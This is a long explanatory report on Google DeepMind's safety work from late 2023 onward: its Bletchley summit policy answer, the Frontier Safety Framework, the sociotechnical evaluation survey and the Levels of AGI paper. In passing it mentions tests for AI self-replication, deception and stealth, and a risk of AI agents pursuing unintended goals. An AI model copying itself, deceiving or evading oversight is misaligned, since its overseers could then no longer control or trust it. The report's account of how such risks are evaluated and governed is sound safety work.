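# Google DeepMind, October to December 2023: safety evaluation, Levels of AGI, the Bletchley summit and Gemini 1.0

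## Google DeepMind in late 2023 and its commitments at Bletchley Park

Google DeepMind is the main artificial intelligence laboratory of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It took its present form in April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014, with its own research team, Google Brain. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, became chief executive of the merged laboratory. Google was under commercial pressure from OpenAI, which had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Google launched its own chatbot, Bard, and set the new laboratory to work on Gemini, a family of models that could compete with OpenAI's.

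In the last three months of 2023, Google DeepMind published a framework for testing the safety of generative AI, took part in the first international AI safety summit, proposed a scale for measuring progress towards human-level AI, and launched Gemini 1.0.

Governments had begun to ask AI companies for commitments. In July 2023 Google and six other companies voluntarily committed at the White House to a set of measures, including testing models for safety before release. That month Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and for sharing information about risks.

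A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A safety evaluation is a test or study of the harm an AI system causes or could cause. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could enable large-scale harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Red teaming means testing a system by acting as its attacker. Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before release, and in this report it mainly refers to testing by people outside the company.

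### The written answer of 27 October 2023

Before the Bletchley Park summit, the UK's technology secretary asked the leading AI companies to describe their safety policies. Six of them, including Google DeepMind, published answers on 27 October. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists nine areas that the request covered. Google DeepMind (2023) counted seven, though its reply covers mostly the same areas.

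Much of the reply describes procedures the company already had. When researchers proposed a new model, or an update to an old one, a Responsible Development and Innovation team checked whether it might pose ethical or safety risks. If it might, that team and the developers wrote an Ethics and Safety Assessment, a standard document that sets out the model's specific risks and benefits, how they could arise, and how the developers intend to address the risks. The teams revised it as the work went on and sometimes consulted outside experts, as they did before releasing the AlphaFold Database of predicted protein structures. Leading models also went through evaluations, which for the language models then in public use covered content safety, fairness and inclusion.

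The assessment and the test results went to the Responsibility and Safety Council, a rotating internal group of senior Google DeepMind leaders that had met regularly for more than five years. The council recommended whether a model should go forward and could attach conditions. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page lists its co-chairs as Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice president for responsibility. When the company described the council to the UK government, it mentioned the SynthID watermark for AI-generated content, which the council had helped to bring about, but did not mention any model the council had stopped.

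The rest of the risk section looks ahead. Google DeepMind used "frontier" for the next generation of models, thought it unlikely that existing ones would need stronger methods, and wanted to prepare early. One approach that it was "exploring" would sort models into categories of potential risk, each with recommended safeguards:

1. Before training, staff would place a model in an initial category by comparing its projected performance with that of similar models already reviewed, with a margin for error.
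2. During training, they would check that the model was not running significantly ahead of the prediction. Models in some categories would already have safeguards at this stage.
3. After training, they would apply the safeguards that belonged to the initial category.
4. Developers who wanted lighter safeguards could go to an expert committee, which would weigh evaluations, red teaming and specialist guidelines and could change the category.

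Under this design, a forecast determines the default safeguards, and anyone who wants to loosen them has to provide evidence. For the riskier categories, the company was considering strict information security, tracking deployments so that it could withdraw a model, internal review before anyone extended a model's abilities, and disclosure to outside parties.

To inform this process, the company was preparing dangerous capability evaluations in four areas: biosecurity, cybersecurity, persuasion and manipulation, and autonomous replication and adaptation, which is roughly a model's ability to copy itself, obtain resources and keep running without human help. It set no test score that would move a model from one category to the next or block its release. The company gave reasons for caution about such thresholds: how safe is "safe enough" is a question of values that has to be settled legitimately,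 a test stops being useful once developers aim at it, and some realistic tests, such as those in a biology laboratory, face practical and legal obstacles.

Those are fair reasons, but an outsider in October 2023 still could not tell what result would have held back a Gemini model. The company's answer is decent evidence that certain teams and procedures existed and of what managers intended to build next. It gives almost no evidence of how well any of this worked, because its account of the review process includes no completed assessment or council decision that a reader could check.

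### How outsiders scored it

Within days, a group of 15 researchers including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist compared the six companies' answers with the 42 practices that the UK government had published on the same date. Their paper, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, gave a policy two points for each practice it met, one for each it might meet, and none for each it failed to meet. At least two people checked every score. Anthropic scored highest with 82%, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft with 75%, OpenAI with 74%, Amazon with 58% and Meta with 48%.

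Google DeepMind lost most of its points on capability scaling, which covers managing risk as models grow stronger, because its policy was still in preparation. Only Anthropic had published one. The reviewers gave Google DeepMind credit for requiring researchers to file a request with a dedicated data team before using data for training. None of the six companies met the practice of inviting outsiders to examine training data or the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, including by rapidly withdrawing a model.

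The 75% figure measures how closely the wording of one document matched that of another, not compliance, and loose wording makes a match easier. All six companies received a pass for conducting research to advance AI safety, which the reviewers took as a sign that the practice might be too vague.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an indefinite halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI, gave a harsher assessment. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), he judged every policy inadequate, rated Anthropic and OpenAI well ahead of the rest, and classed Google DeepMind's answer as "low-content corporate platitudes". An early draft ranked it below Microsoft's, but Soares moved it up after Matthew Gray, who had read the answers more closely, objected. Gray argued that Google DeepMind matched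 or beat Microsoft in all nine areas and had written openly about a system helping someone to assemble a bioweapon, whereas Microsoft never mentioned biological risks or catastrophes.

Gray also made a good criticism of the company's answer on monitoring for misuse, which the UK government had asked about. The company described how it tracked use of AlphaFold, its protein-structure model, but it used the figures to tally benefits to science and did not discuss whether anyone was producing harmful proteins. Gray doubted that readers can learn much from such documents unless a company writes something plainly foolish, and wanted to look at track records instead.

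### Hassabis and the summit

Hassabis was blunter about AI risk than his company was in its documents. In May 2023 he had signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In an interview with the Guardian on 24 October, he argued that the world should take AI risk as seriously as climate change, and that governments had been too slow to coordinate on climate and must not repeat that delay. He suggested starting with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science for governments, possibly followed by an AI equivalent of CERN, the shared European physics laboratory, or of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He also rejected Silicon Valley's motto of moving fast and breaking things, as he had in an interview with Time that January.

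There is little record of what he did at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The official statement on testing lists organisations, not individuals, and Google and Google DeepMind appear as separate entries among the ten industry participants.

The agreements reached at the summit are better documented. On the first day, the countries present adopted the Bletchley Declaration, a general text on the opportunities and risks of AI. On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the European Union met the companies to discuss testing. China had joined the declaration but was not in this group. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models against risks to national security, safety and society. Developers remained responsible for devising and conducting safety tests. Governments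 acknowledged a growing role in seeing that external evaluations take place before and after release, and the UK launched an AI Safety Institute to carry out some of them.

In that statement, governments only "plan" to invest and collaborate, and the participants share an "ambition" to put the outcomes into practice. It sets no deadline, does not describe the access testers would get, and gives no one the power to delay a release. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the same meeting in firmer terms. According to the summary, countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" before release, and the companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models. This was a voluntary understanding, though someone who had read only the summary could take it for a duty. Several participants argued that governments would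 in time have to put voluntary commitments on a legal footing. Another suggestion was to presume some models dangerous until their developers had shown them to be safe.

### From an exploratory process to a published framework

Google DeepMind published the missing scaling policy on 17 May 2024, less than seven months after its answer to the UK government and just before the second summit, in Seoul. This first version of the Frontier Safety Framework introduced Critical Capability Levels, the levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. In the same week, Google DeepMind (2024) also cited early published research on evaluating critical capabilities such as deception. On these two points, the company did what it had told the government it was preparing to do.

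Google DeepMind (2024) covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research and development. It included the last because a model that speeds up AI research could make every other risk harder to manage. It omitted persuasion and manipulation, which had been one of the four areas in the 2023 answer. The current edition includes this area again as "harmful manipulation", with an exploratory label.

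That edition is version 3.1, of 17 April 2026, the fourth in just under two years. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, found it was still the newest in late September. Its five critical levels cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, a substantial acceleration of AI development, and full automation of the work of any Google team that improves AI. Version 3.1 also adds two lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm, one for weapons and one for a model's stealth and awareness of its own situation.

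Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also describes the steps leading to a model's release. Staff assess a new frontier model against the critical levels before its first external deployment, using what the company calls early warning evaluations. Each critical level has an alert threshold somewhat below it, so that a model should trigger a review before reaching the level. If a model reaches a critical level, the developers apply safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Staff can skip the assessment for low-risk releases to a few trusted testers.

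Under the October 2023 process, the company would have applied safeguards based on a forecast and could have relaxed them if evidence supported it. It now treats a model that reaches no level in testing as an acceptable risk for further development and release, although it may still apply safeguards earlier. Safety therefore depends more on the tests being accurate, and in 2023 the company itself had warned against treating evaluations as a failsafe.

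The thresholds exist now, but they are described in words, such as meaningful help to "low to medium resourced actors" in attacks of severe scale. Google DeepMind concedes that deciding whether test results meet them will often involve subjective judgement. If rivals have already released similar models with few safeguards, it may also reason that releasing its own adds little risk. That reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every company applies it, the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest.

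*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review of the update, welcomes the tracked levels and the stronger security standard but finds the new governance section "thin" and the framework still dependent on internal judgement. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, published grades from seven outside reviewers. They gave Google DeepMind a C, and the top mark, Anthropic's, was only a C+. The panel held that Google DeepMind and three other companies had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger points, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Several panel members have long warned about advanced AI, and they worked largely from public documents, so the grades share some of the limits of the 2023 scoring.

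Google has shown restraint at least once recently. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 Google said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public for the time being. An outsider can learn more from a decision like that than from a procedure, because withholding a model has a commercial cost.

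DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) described a plan to move a responsibility team of about 90 people out of Google DeepMind in early September and into the organisation that handles Google's lobbying and public policy. Some staff feared the move would make the team less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. It is unclear whether this team ran the Ethics and Safety Assessments in 2023.

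### The pledges on weapons and surveillance

In its 2023 answer, the company repeated the four kinds of AI that Google's AI Principles of 2018 ruled out: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. Google removed this list on 4 February 2025. In a blog post explaining the revision, Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, pointed to global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. In the new text, Google promises human oversight and due diligence in line with international law and human rights, but no longer excludes weapons or surveillance by name.

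Google DeepMind dates version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework to the same day, so the company expanded one set of rules as it cut another. The framework addresses severe harm from a model's capabilities, while the old list restricted what Google would build and for whom. The cut also affected the work of the Responsibility and Safety Council, though not the council itself, because its task was to help uphold the AI Principles.

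### Who gets to test the models

Despite the Bletchley understanding on testing, Politico reported in April 2024 that the UK's AI Safety Institute was struggling to get access to new models before release. The report centred on Google DeepMind's rivals OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. A month later, in Seoul, Google and 15 other firms signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were also voluntary. They included a promise to be open about how outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing a model's risks.

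Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report on the model. In August 2025 some 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google told Time that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the UK institute, had examined Gemini 2.5. The two positions are partly compatible, because testing can take place without the public learning in time who did it, when, or with what result. Neither the Bletchley statement nor the Seoul commitments gave anyone the means to require a company to disclose this. Under the 2026 framework, Google "may" involve external actors, including governments, in assessing a model where it considers this appropriate.

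Hassabis has continued to argue for rules that would bind more than one company. In interviews in early 2025, he still spoke of a CERN for advanced AI, alongside an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to 赵's *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务*, written for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, he proposed a narrower plan in July 2026 and had discussed it with politicians in several countries. The AI industry would regulate itself through a US-led body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. A month later he gave up the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind. AFP's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026) reports that he became chair of the laboratory and chief scientist of Alphabet, while Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, took charge of operations and Gemini.

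## The October 2023 survey of safety tests for generative AI

On 19 October 2023, Google DeepMind announced a paper on how to test generative AI (systems that produce new text, images, audio or video) for harm. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposed a framework for such tests, then collected existing tests and sorted them by it.

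Their premise comes from safety engineering. Industries that handled hazardous materials in tightly controlled settings used to assess a whole process by checking how each part could fail. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued that this method fails where people and software interact freely, because the danger can lie in the interaction. Weidinger and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. A model that invents facts is a bigger problem in a news app than in a tool for writing fiction, and testing the model alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

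### Three layers of testing

The framework has three layers, each of which takes in more context:

- Capability evaluation tests the AI system or its parts in isolation. Testers may look at its outputs, its training data, its filters or its energy use.
- Human interaction evaluation studies people who use the system or are exposed to it. It covers whether the system works equally well for different groups, and side effects such as relying on it too much.
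- Systemic impact evaluation studies effects on society, the economy and the environment, such as changes in employment or the water that data centres take from local sources.

Researchers can work on the layers in any order, and no layer ranks above another. Before a model is released, they can inspect its training data, study why people believe false claims, and measure what a comparable older technology did to the economy. The boundaries between layers are gradual. Red teaming usually tests a model's capabilities, but it becomes a study of human interaction if the researchers record how much trouble the attacker had.

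The survey uses misinformation as its main example. At the capability layer, a tester can check how often a model makes false statements. One benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), TruthfulQA, measures how often a model repeats falsehoods learned from human writing. Such tests are easy to repeat, but their reference answers go out of date and they work poorly for disputed political questions. They also don't measure whether a falsehood causes harm. A generated video of a cat scuba diving is false but unlikely to fool anyone, whereas an AI-generated image in May 2023 led several news outlets to report an explosion at the Pentagon, and US stocks briefly fell.

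At the human interaction layer, researchers can test whether people recognise generated content, or whether seeing it changes what they believe. Several studies cited in the paper found that AI-generated misinformation deceived people more easily than misinformation made by humans. Experiments can also show when a safeguard backfires. Earlier research found that labelling some items as fake can make people more inclined to believe unlabelled ones. Such experiments are good at isolating causes, but they take place in artificial settings, often with small groups of educated people from rich countries. An effect too small for them to detect could still matter across millions of users.

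At the systemic layer, researchers can track public trust in the media or measure how much synthetic content circulates. One study compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in places with different levels of access to ChatGPT. But many things affect trust in the media, and by the time a decline shows up in the data, the system is already in wide use.

### What the survey found

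To see which layers existing tests covered, the authors and their reviewers listed every evaluation they knew of up to 10 October 2023. They included a publication if it described an evaluation and reported results from applying it to a generative system. An evaluation could be a set of inputs with a metric, or a method such as red teaming or a user study. They classified each evaluation by layer, type of output, and six areas of harm compiled from earlier work.

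| Harm area | Example of a harm |
|---|---|
| Representation and toxicity | Worse output for prompts in languages other than English |
| Misinformation | A synthetic video of a nuclear explosion causes panic |
| Information and safety | A model leaks private data or explains how to make a biohazard |
| Malicious use | A fraudster imitates a relative's voice |
| Human autonomy and integrity | An AI companion persuades someone to harm themselves |
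| Socioeconomic and environmental | Illustrators face lower pay and less secure work |

Weidinger and Isaac (2023) reported in the company's announcement, *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, that 85.6% of the evaluations were at the capability layer, 9.1% at the human interaction layer and 5.3% at the systemic layer. Of all the evaluations, 75% targeted text, only four dealt with audio and none dealt with video. From these figures, Weidinger and Isaac identified three gaps, in coverage, context and multimodal testing.

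The coverage gap is a shortage of tests for some harms, especially in information and safety, human autonomy, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Even representation, for which the survey found 83 evaluations, was not fully covered. Sixty of the 83 covered text only, and 17% covered bias linking binary gender to occupation, such as a model that assumes nurses are women. Several benchmarks for discrimination considered only binary gender or skin colour and left out age, disability, religion, nationality and social class.

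According to the paper, researchers built two well-known datasets, Winogender and Winobias, for the narrow language-processing problem of working out which person a pronoun refers to. Developers in a hurry then reused them as general measures of bias, a much broader harm, and people who tested image generators copied the idea. This became a standard way to measure bias largely because the datasets already existed.

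The context gap is the shortage of tests at the two outer layers. The survey attributes it partly to companies' model launch reports, which focus on capabilities.

The multimodal gap concerns systems that take in or produce more than one of text, images, audio and video. Combining these can create a harm that none contains alone. For example, the caption "these smell bad" is harmless beside a picture of a skunk but may be harassment beside a picture of a group of people. As a stopgap, the authors suggest adapting tests made for text, transcribing speech or captioning images so that text tests can be used on them, and using AI models as judges. They note that a transcript loses sarcasm and cannot show that a recording imitates a real person's voice, that a captioning system adds its own biases, and that a model judging another from the same family may share its blind spots.

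### Who should run the tests

The survey assigns each layer of testing to whoever is best placed to do it, though none of these roles is exclusive. Model developers have primary responsibility for testing capabilities, and companies that build applications have it for testing human interaction. Governments, civil society groups and other third parties are often best placed to study systemic impact. The survey also recommends independent testers who keep their tests hidden from developers, so that nobody can train a model to pass them. Results must reach people who can delay or stop a release.

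This division still leaves a company like Google with a large role. Google builds both models and the products that use them, and the paper accepts that such a company may be responsible for the first two layers. Google also holds much of the evidence for the third. A university can study the labour market without Google's help, but it cannot see who uses a Google model or for what. The paper acknowledges that application developers may be well placed to study systemic effects because of the usage data they may hold, but it proposes no duty to share those data.

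### How far the evidence goes

The survey began with what a group of researchers already knew. People who work on AI models probably know more benchmarks than labour studies, so some of the imbalance between layers could come from who made the list. The researchers say they do not assume the survey is complete, and they released the list publicly so that others could add to it.

The survey counted only tests that had been applied to a generative system. Tests for hateful or extremist videos existed in 2023, but nobody had used them on such a system, so the survey excluded them. "None for video" therefore means only that no published test had yet been used on a video generator.

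Counting also gives a quick benchmark the same weight as a long field study. Benchmarks take less work, so there will always be more of them, and the 85.6% figure is little evidence of effort or quality. The researchers concede that the number of tests cannot show whether a risk is well covered. They rely instead on the empty categories, because nobody can currently measure a harm in a medium where no test for it exists. That argument is sound, and it makes the survey's zeros and near-zeros more informative than its percentages.

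The most serious difficulty is with the systemic layer. Its effects are hard to attribute to one system, and the best evidence comes too late to prevent the first harm. "Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems" offers partial remedies: limited releases with close monitoring, forecasts, comparisons with older technologies, and natural experiments in which a policy change gives some places access before others. All have weaknesses. A small pilot can find an effect that disappears once everyone adopts the technology, and a forecast that a job is exposed to AI does not show whether the worker will become more productive or lose the job. The paper concludes that testing will always miss some harms, so companies also need to monitor systems after release and be able to suspend them. This is a persuasive argument for more than capability tests, but it gives developers little guidance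 on how much systemic evidence is enough to release a model.

### Google's own disclosure

Another objection concerned Google's own transparency. On 18 October 2023, the day before Google DeepMind's announcement, researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton published a transparency index of ten AI companies. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) explains that the index scored each company's leading model on 100 points of disclosure, including training data, labour, computing resources, risks and use. Meta scored highest with 54, Google's PaLM 2 scored 40, and the lowest score was 12.

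In *This week in AI* (2023), a TechCrunch columnist called that score measly and contrasted it with the DeepMind paper, published just before the Bletchley summit. The columnist acknowledged that DeepMind had not directly built PaLM 2, but saw little pressure from its parent company to be more open. DeepMind had also promised the UK government early or priority access to its models, and the columnist asked whether such steps were "merely performative". The score of 40 was slightly above the average, which Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues put at 37 in a follow-up to the index. The index also measures disclosure rather than conduct, so a company that admitted to underpaying its workers would still earn the point for disclosing their pay. None of this affects the paper's argument for three layers, but it does bear on whether outsiders could do the work the paper assigns to them, because in 2023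 no company in the index disclosed how many people depended on its model or where they were.

Two years later, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Google lost six points and was among seven companies in the middle of the ranking, whose scores averaged 36. The index had new and stricter indicators by then, so comparisons with earlier years are rough. Usage data and impact were still among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Google earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

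### Whether the gaps have narrowed

In April 2024, *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) described Google DeepMind's own practice, which divided safety tests into two kinds. Development evaluations help a team improve a model while building it. Assurance evaluations inform the release decision and use prompts that the development team has not seen. This follows the 2023 paper's advice to keep some tests away from developers, although the separation here was between teams at one company, and the 2023 paper had also recommended outside testers.

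According to the 2024 report, internal reviews of early multimodal models showed that the company needed better ways to measure bias across combinations of images, video and text, and its researchers adopted some existing tests and developed others. This was modest progress on the multimodal gap, but there was less progress on context. The teams testing Gemini focused on model outputs and mainly used benchmarks with automatic grading, supplemented by people who adapted their attacks during a conversation. The report describes human interaction studies as an area of expansion for the company. It also cites the 2023 argument that different organisations can share the work, which a developer can easily use to justify evaluating only at the capability layer.

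A more rigorous version of the survey, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), appeared in October 2024. The researchers searched academic databases and the websites of policy organisations, read the technical documents of major models, followed citations and invited submissions. They found more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023. There were now 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity, and 23% of these measured links between binary gender and occupation. There were still four evaluations for audio and none for video, and most evaluations still covered only the model itself.

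The systematic search found the same broad pattern, which answers much of the complaint about sampling. However, malicious use replaced information and safety as one of the three areas most lacking in tests, so the ranking of neglected harms is less certain than the overall imbalance. The search covered only publications in English, and many of the same researchers carried it out. Because its cut-off was only about two months after the first survey's, it confirms the pattern for 2023 but cannot show a trend.

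Later evidence on the trend is indirect and mostly discouraging. Apollo Research, which works with governments and AI developers on safety tests, warned in *The Evals Gap* (2024) that policymakers and companies overestimate how many high-quality tests exist and underestimate how long they take to develop. In March 2025, *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* again called for metrics that apply to real-world performance, and for institutions and norms to support testing, as aerospace and drug development have. By the end of that year, Wan and colleagues found that leading models went through a wide range of tests, but that companies often disclosed too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat them. Only some companies let third parties assess a model before release.

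Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework now covers manipulation, though only on an exploratory basis. In the survey, manipulation falls under human autonomy, one of the least tested areas in 2023.

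## The November 2023 paper defining levels of AGI

On 4 November 2023, two days after the Bletchley summit ended, eight Google DeepMind researchers posted a proposal for measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term usually means AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. Meredith Ringel Morris was the lead author, and her co-authors included Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who had helped popularise the term in the early 2000s.

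In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) wrote that 100 AI experts would probably give 100 related but different definitions of AGI. They wanted a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and tracking progress, like the car industry's numbered levels of driving automation. They ran no experiments and placed example systems on their scale by judgement.

### What earlier definitions lacked

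The researchers reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI. One was the Turing test, in which a person tries to tell a machine's text from a human's. Language models already passed some versions of it, and the test often shows how easy people are to fool.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that does most "economically valuable work" better than people. Morris and colleagues liked the focus on what a system can do, and saw economic value as a possible measure. But the definition may miss abilities without a clear economic value, such as emotional intelligence. It also implies that a system must be deployed to count as AGI, though a capable system might be kept out of the workplace for legal or ethical reasons.

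Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the leading chatbots of mid-2023 were already AGI, because they could discuss many topics, work in several languages and learn from a few examples. Morris and colleagues agreed that breadth is crucial but thought it insufficient, because a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, does not yet perform well enough to count as AGI.

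From the review they drew six principles for a definition of AGI:

1. It should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. AGI need not think like a human or be conscious.
2. It should cover both generality (how many tasks a system can do) and performance (how well it does them).
3. It should require cognitive and metacognitive abilities, but not physical ones. Metacognitive abilities include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.
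4. It should depend on a system's potential, not on whether anyone has deployed it.
5. It should use realistic tasks that people value, even if these are hard to score automatically.
6. It should describe stages on the path to AGI, not a single endpoint.

### The performance scale

The scale has five levels of performance above a baseline of no AI. Each applies to narrow systems, which do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and to general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks.

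| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | Not yet achieved |
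| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | Not yet achieved |

Levels above Emerging are defined by comparison with adults who have the relevant skill, so testers would compare a system's written English only with that of literate, fluent adults. A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a few outstanding abilities do not raise it.

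"Levels of AGI" used this rule to class the language models of September 2023 as Emerging AGI. It rated them Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. The paper gave no test scores for these ratings and called them approximate.

"Levels of AGI" also distinguished what a system can achieve from what its users achieve with it. It rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, but possibly only Competent in practice, because most people could not write prompts that produced its best work.

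### The autonomy scale

A separate scale describes how people and an AI system divide the work.

| Step | Division of work | Example | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A human does everything | Sketching with a pencil | No new ones |
| 1: Tool | A human controls the task and automates routine parts | Using a search engine | Loss of skills, disruption of industries |
| 2: Consultant | The AI has a substantial role, but only when asked | Summarising documents | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
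| 3: Collaborator | Human and AI coordinate as equals | Training with a chess program | One-sided attachment to an AI, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads and a human guides or assists | Advancing scientific discovery | Mass job losses, a decline in humans' sense of being special |
| 5: Agent | The AI works fully autonomously | A personal assistant that acts alone, not yet possible in 2023 | AI pursuing unintended goals, concentration of power |

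Morris and colleagues argued that greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but designers and users still choose how much to allow and may reasonably choose less than a system could handle. Even when fully self-driving cars are common, people will need cars without automation for learning to drive and for extreme weather in which sensors fail. The risk therefore depends on both the system's abilities and the role people give it.

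"Levels of AGI" predicts that job displacement will become a concern around Expert AGI, and that most worries about human extinction will arise at the top two levels. It leans towards including dangerous abilities, such as deception, in a future AGI benchmark, but warns that a public test could help malicious people train models to have them. Google DeepMind's later Frontier Safety Framework ties safeguards to particular dangerous capabilities, not to levels of AGI.

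### How a rating could change without the system changing

The definition left open what share of tasks a system must perform at a given level to be rated at that level. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks. A system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on seven and does about as well as an unskilled person on the other three. It is Competent AGI if a majority of tasks is enough, but only Emerging AGI if the rule requires 90%.

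The choice of tasks matters as much as the pass mark. If the three failed tasks include learning a new skill and the testers make it compulsory, the system is not Competent under either rule. It is Competent under both if the testers drop all three tasks as unimportant.

Morris and colleagues acknowledged these gaps. They expected the required share of tasks to be very high but probably below 100%, because individual people's abilities are also uneven, and they left the exact figure to further research. They did not propose a benchmark because they thought building one would need people from many organisations and disciplines. They wanted any such benchmark to keep growing, since nobody can list every task a general system might do. They also left open whether the humans in the comparison should be allowed to use tools, including AI tools.

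Rejecting a rating is therefore easier than confirming one. A critic only needs to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot, while a developer needs an agreed benchmark.

### Reception and objections

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the paper in issue 348 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He wrote that defining terms was a "soul-draining" start to every AI policy project, and he hoped that people could now point to this definition and move on to what to do about AGI. He called it falsifiable and useful because researchers can measure human performance. That praise is fair for claims that a system has reached a level, since a clear failure can undermine them. Claims that a system has not reached a level are harder to falsify, because nobody had agreed which tasks would settle the question.

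In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) question whether any definition of AGI can be a neutral common language. They argue that intelligence, like health, is a concept that both describes and evaluates, so anyone who defines it has to decide which abilities are worth having. They do not consider this a flaw, but they want the values involved to be stated and people affected by AI to have a say in choosing them.

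Several of their criticisms apply directly to the 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues. It presents shared standards as useful without explaining for whom. It also assumes that one scale can serve to compare models, assess risks and measure progress, although the best standard for each may differ. The paper draws an analogy with the levels of driving automation, which earlier critics had said promoted a single expert-led vision of automated transport, although they were supposedly just a technical vocabulary.

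Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also call the exclusion of physical tasks unexplained, but Morris and colleagues did give some explanation. They noted that most definitions concern non-physical tasks and that robotics lagged behind. This is a weak reason, because a task that is difficult for current AI can still be relevant to general intelligence. On values more broadly, Morris and colleagues can cite their fifth principle, which includes social and artistic value, and their call for many perspectives on the benchmark. They did not explain who would make the final decisions.

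For now, Google DeepMind largely controls how its AGI scale is applied and revised. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, notes that the choice of benchmarks, certification and future revisions remain linked to the company, and that no set procedure governs changes. The audit does not treat this as evidence of a strategic motive behind the Emerging rating. Even so, Google DeepMind has an interest in where the lines between levels fall, because it builds the kind of models being rated.

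The comparison group is another value choice with large effects. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd defends using skilled adults as the comparison group. He argues that employers fill most jobs with people who specialise in them, so beating a randomly chosen person means little. Yet Morris and colleagues did not apply their own rule consistently. They justified DALL-E 2's Expert rating by saying that it makes better images than most people can draw, which is a much lower bar than the 90th percentile of skilled illustrators.

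### Uneven abilities behind one label

A single level can also hide large differences between a system's abilities. The scale has only two categories of generality, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed five levels of generality instead.

Morris returned to the problem with a partly different team. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) proposed publishing a profile of strengths and weaknesses alongside the level. For each task *i*, they compare the model's score *x* with the human average *μ*, using the standard deviation *σ*, a measure of how much people's scores vary:

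z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i

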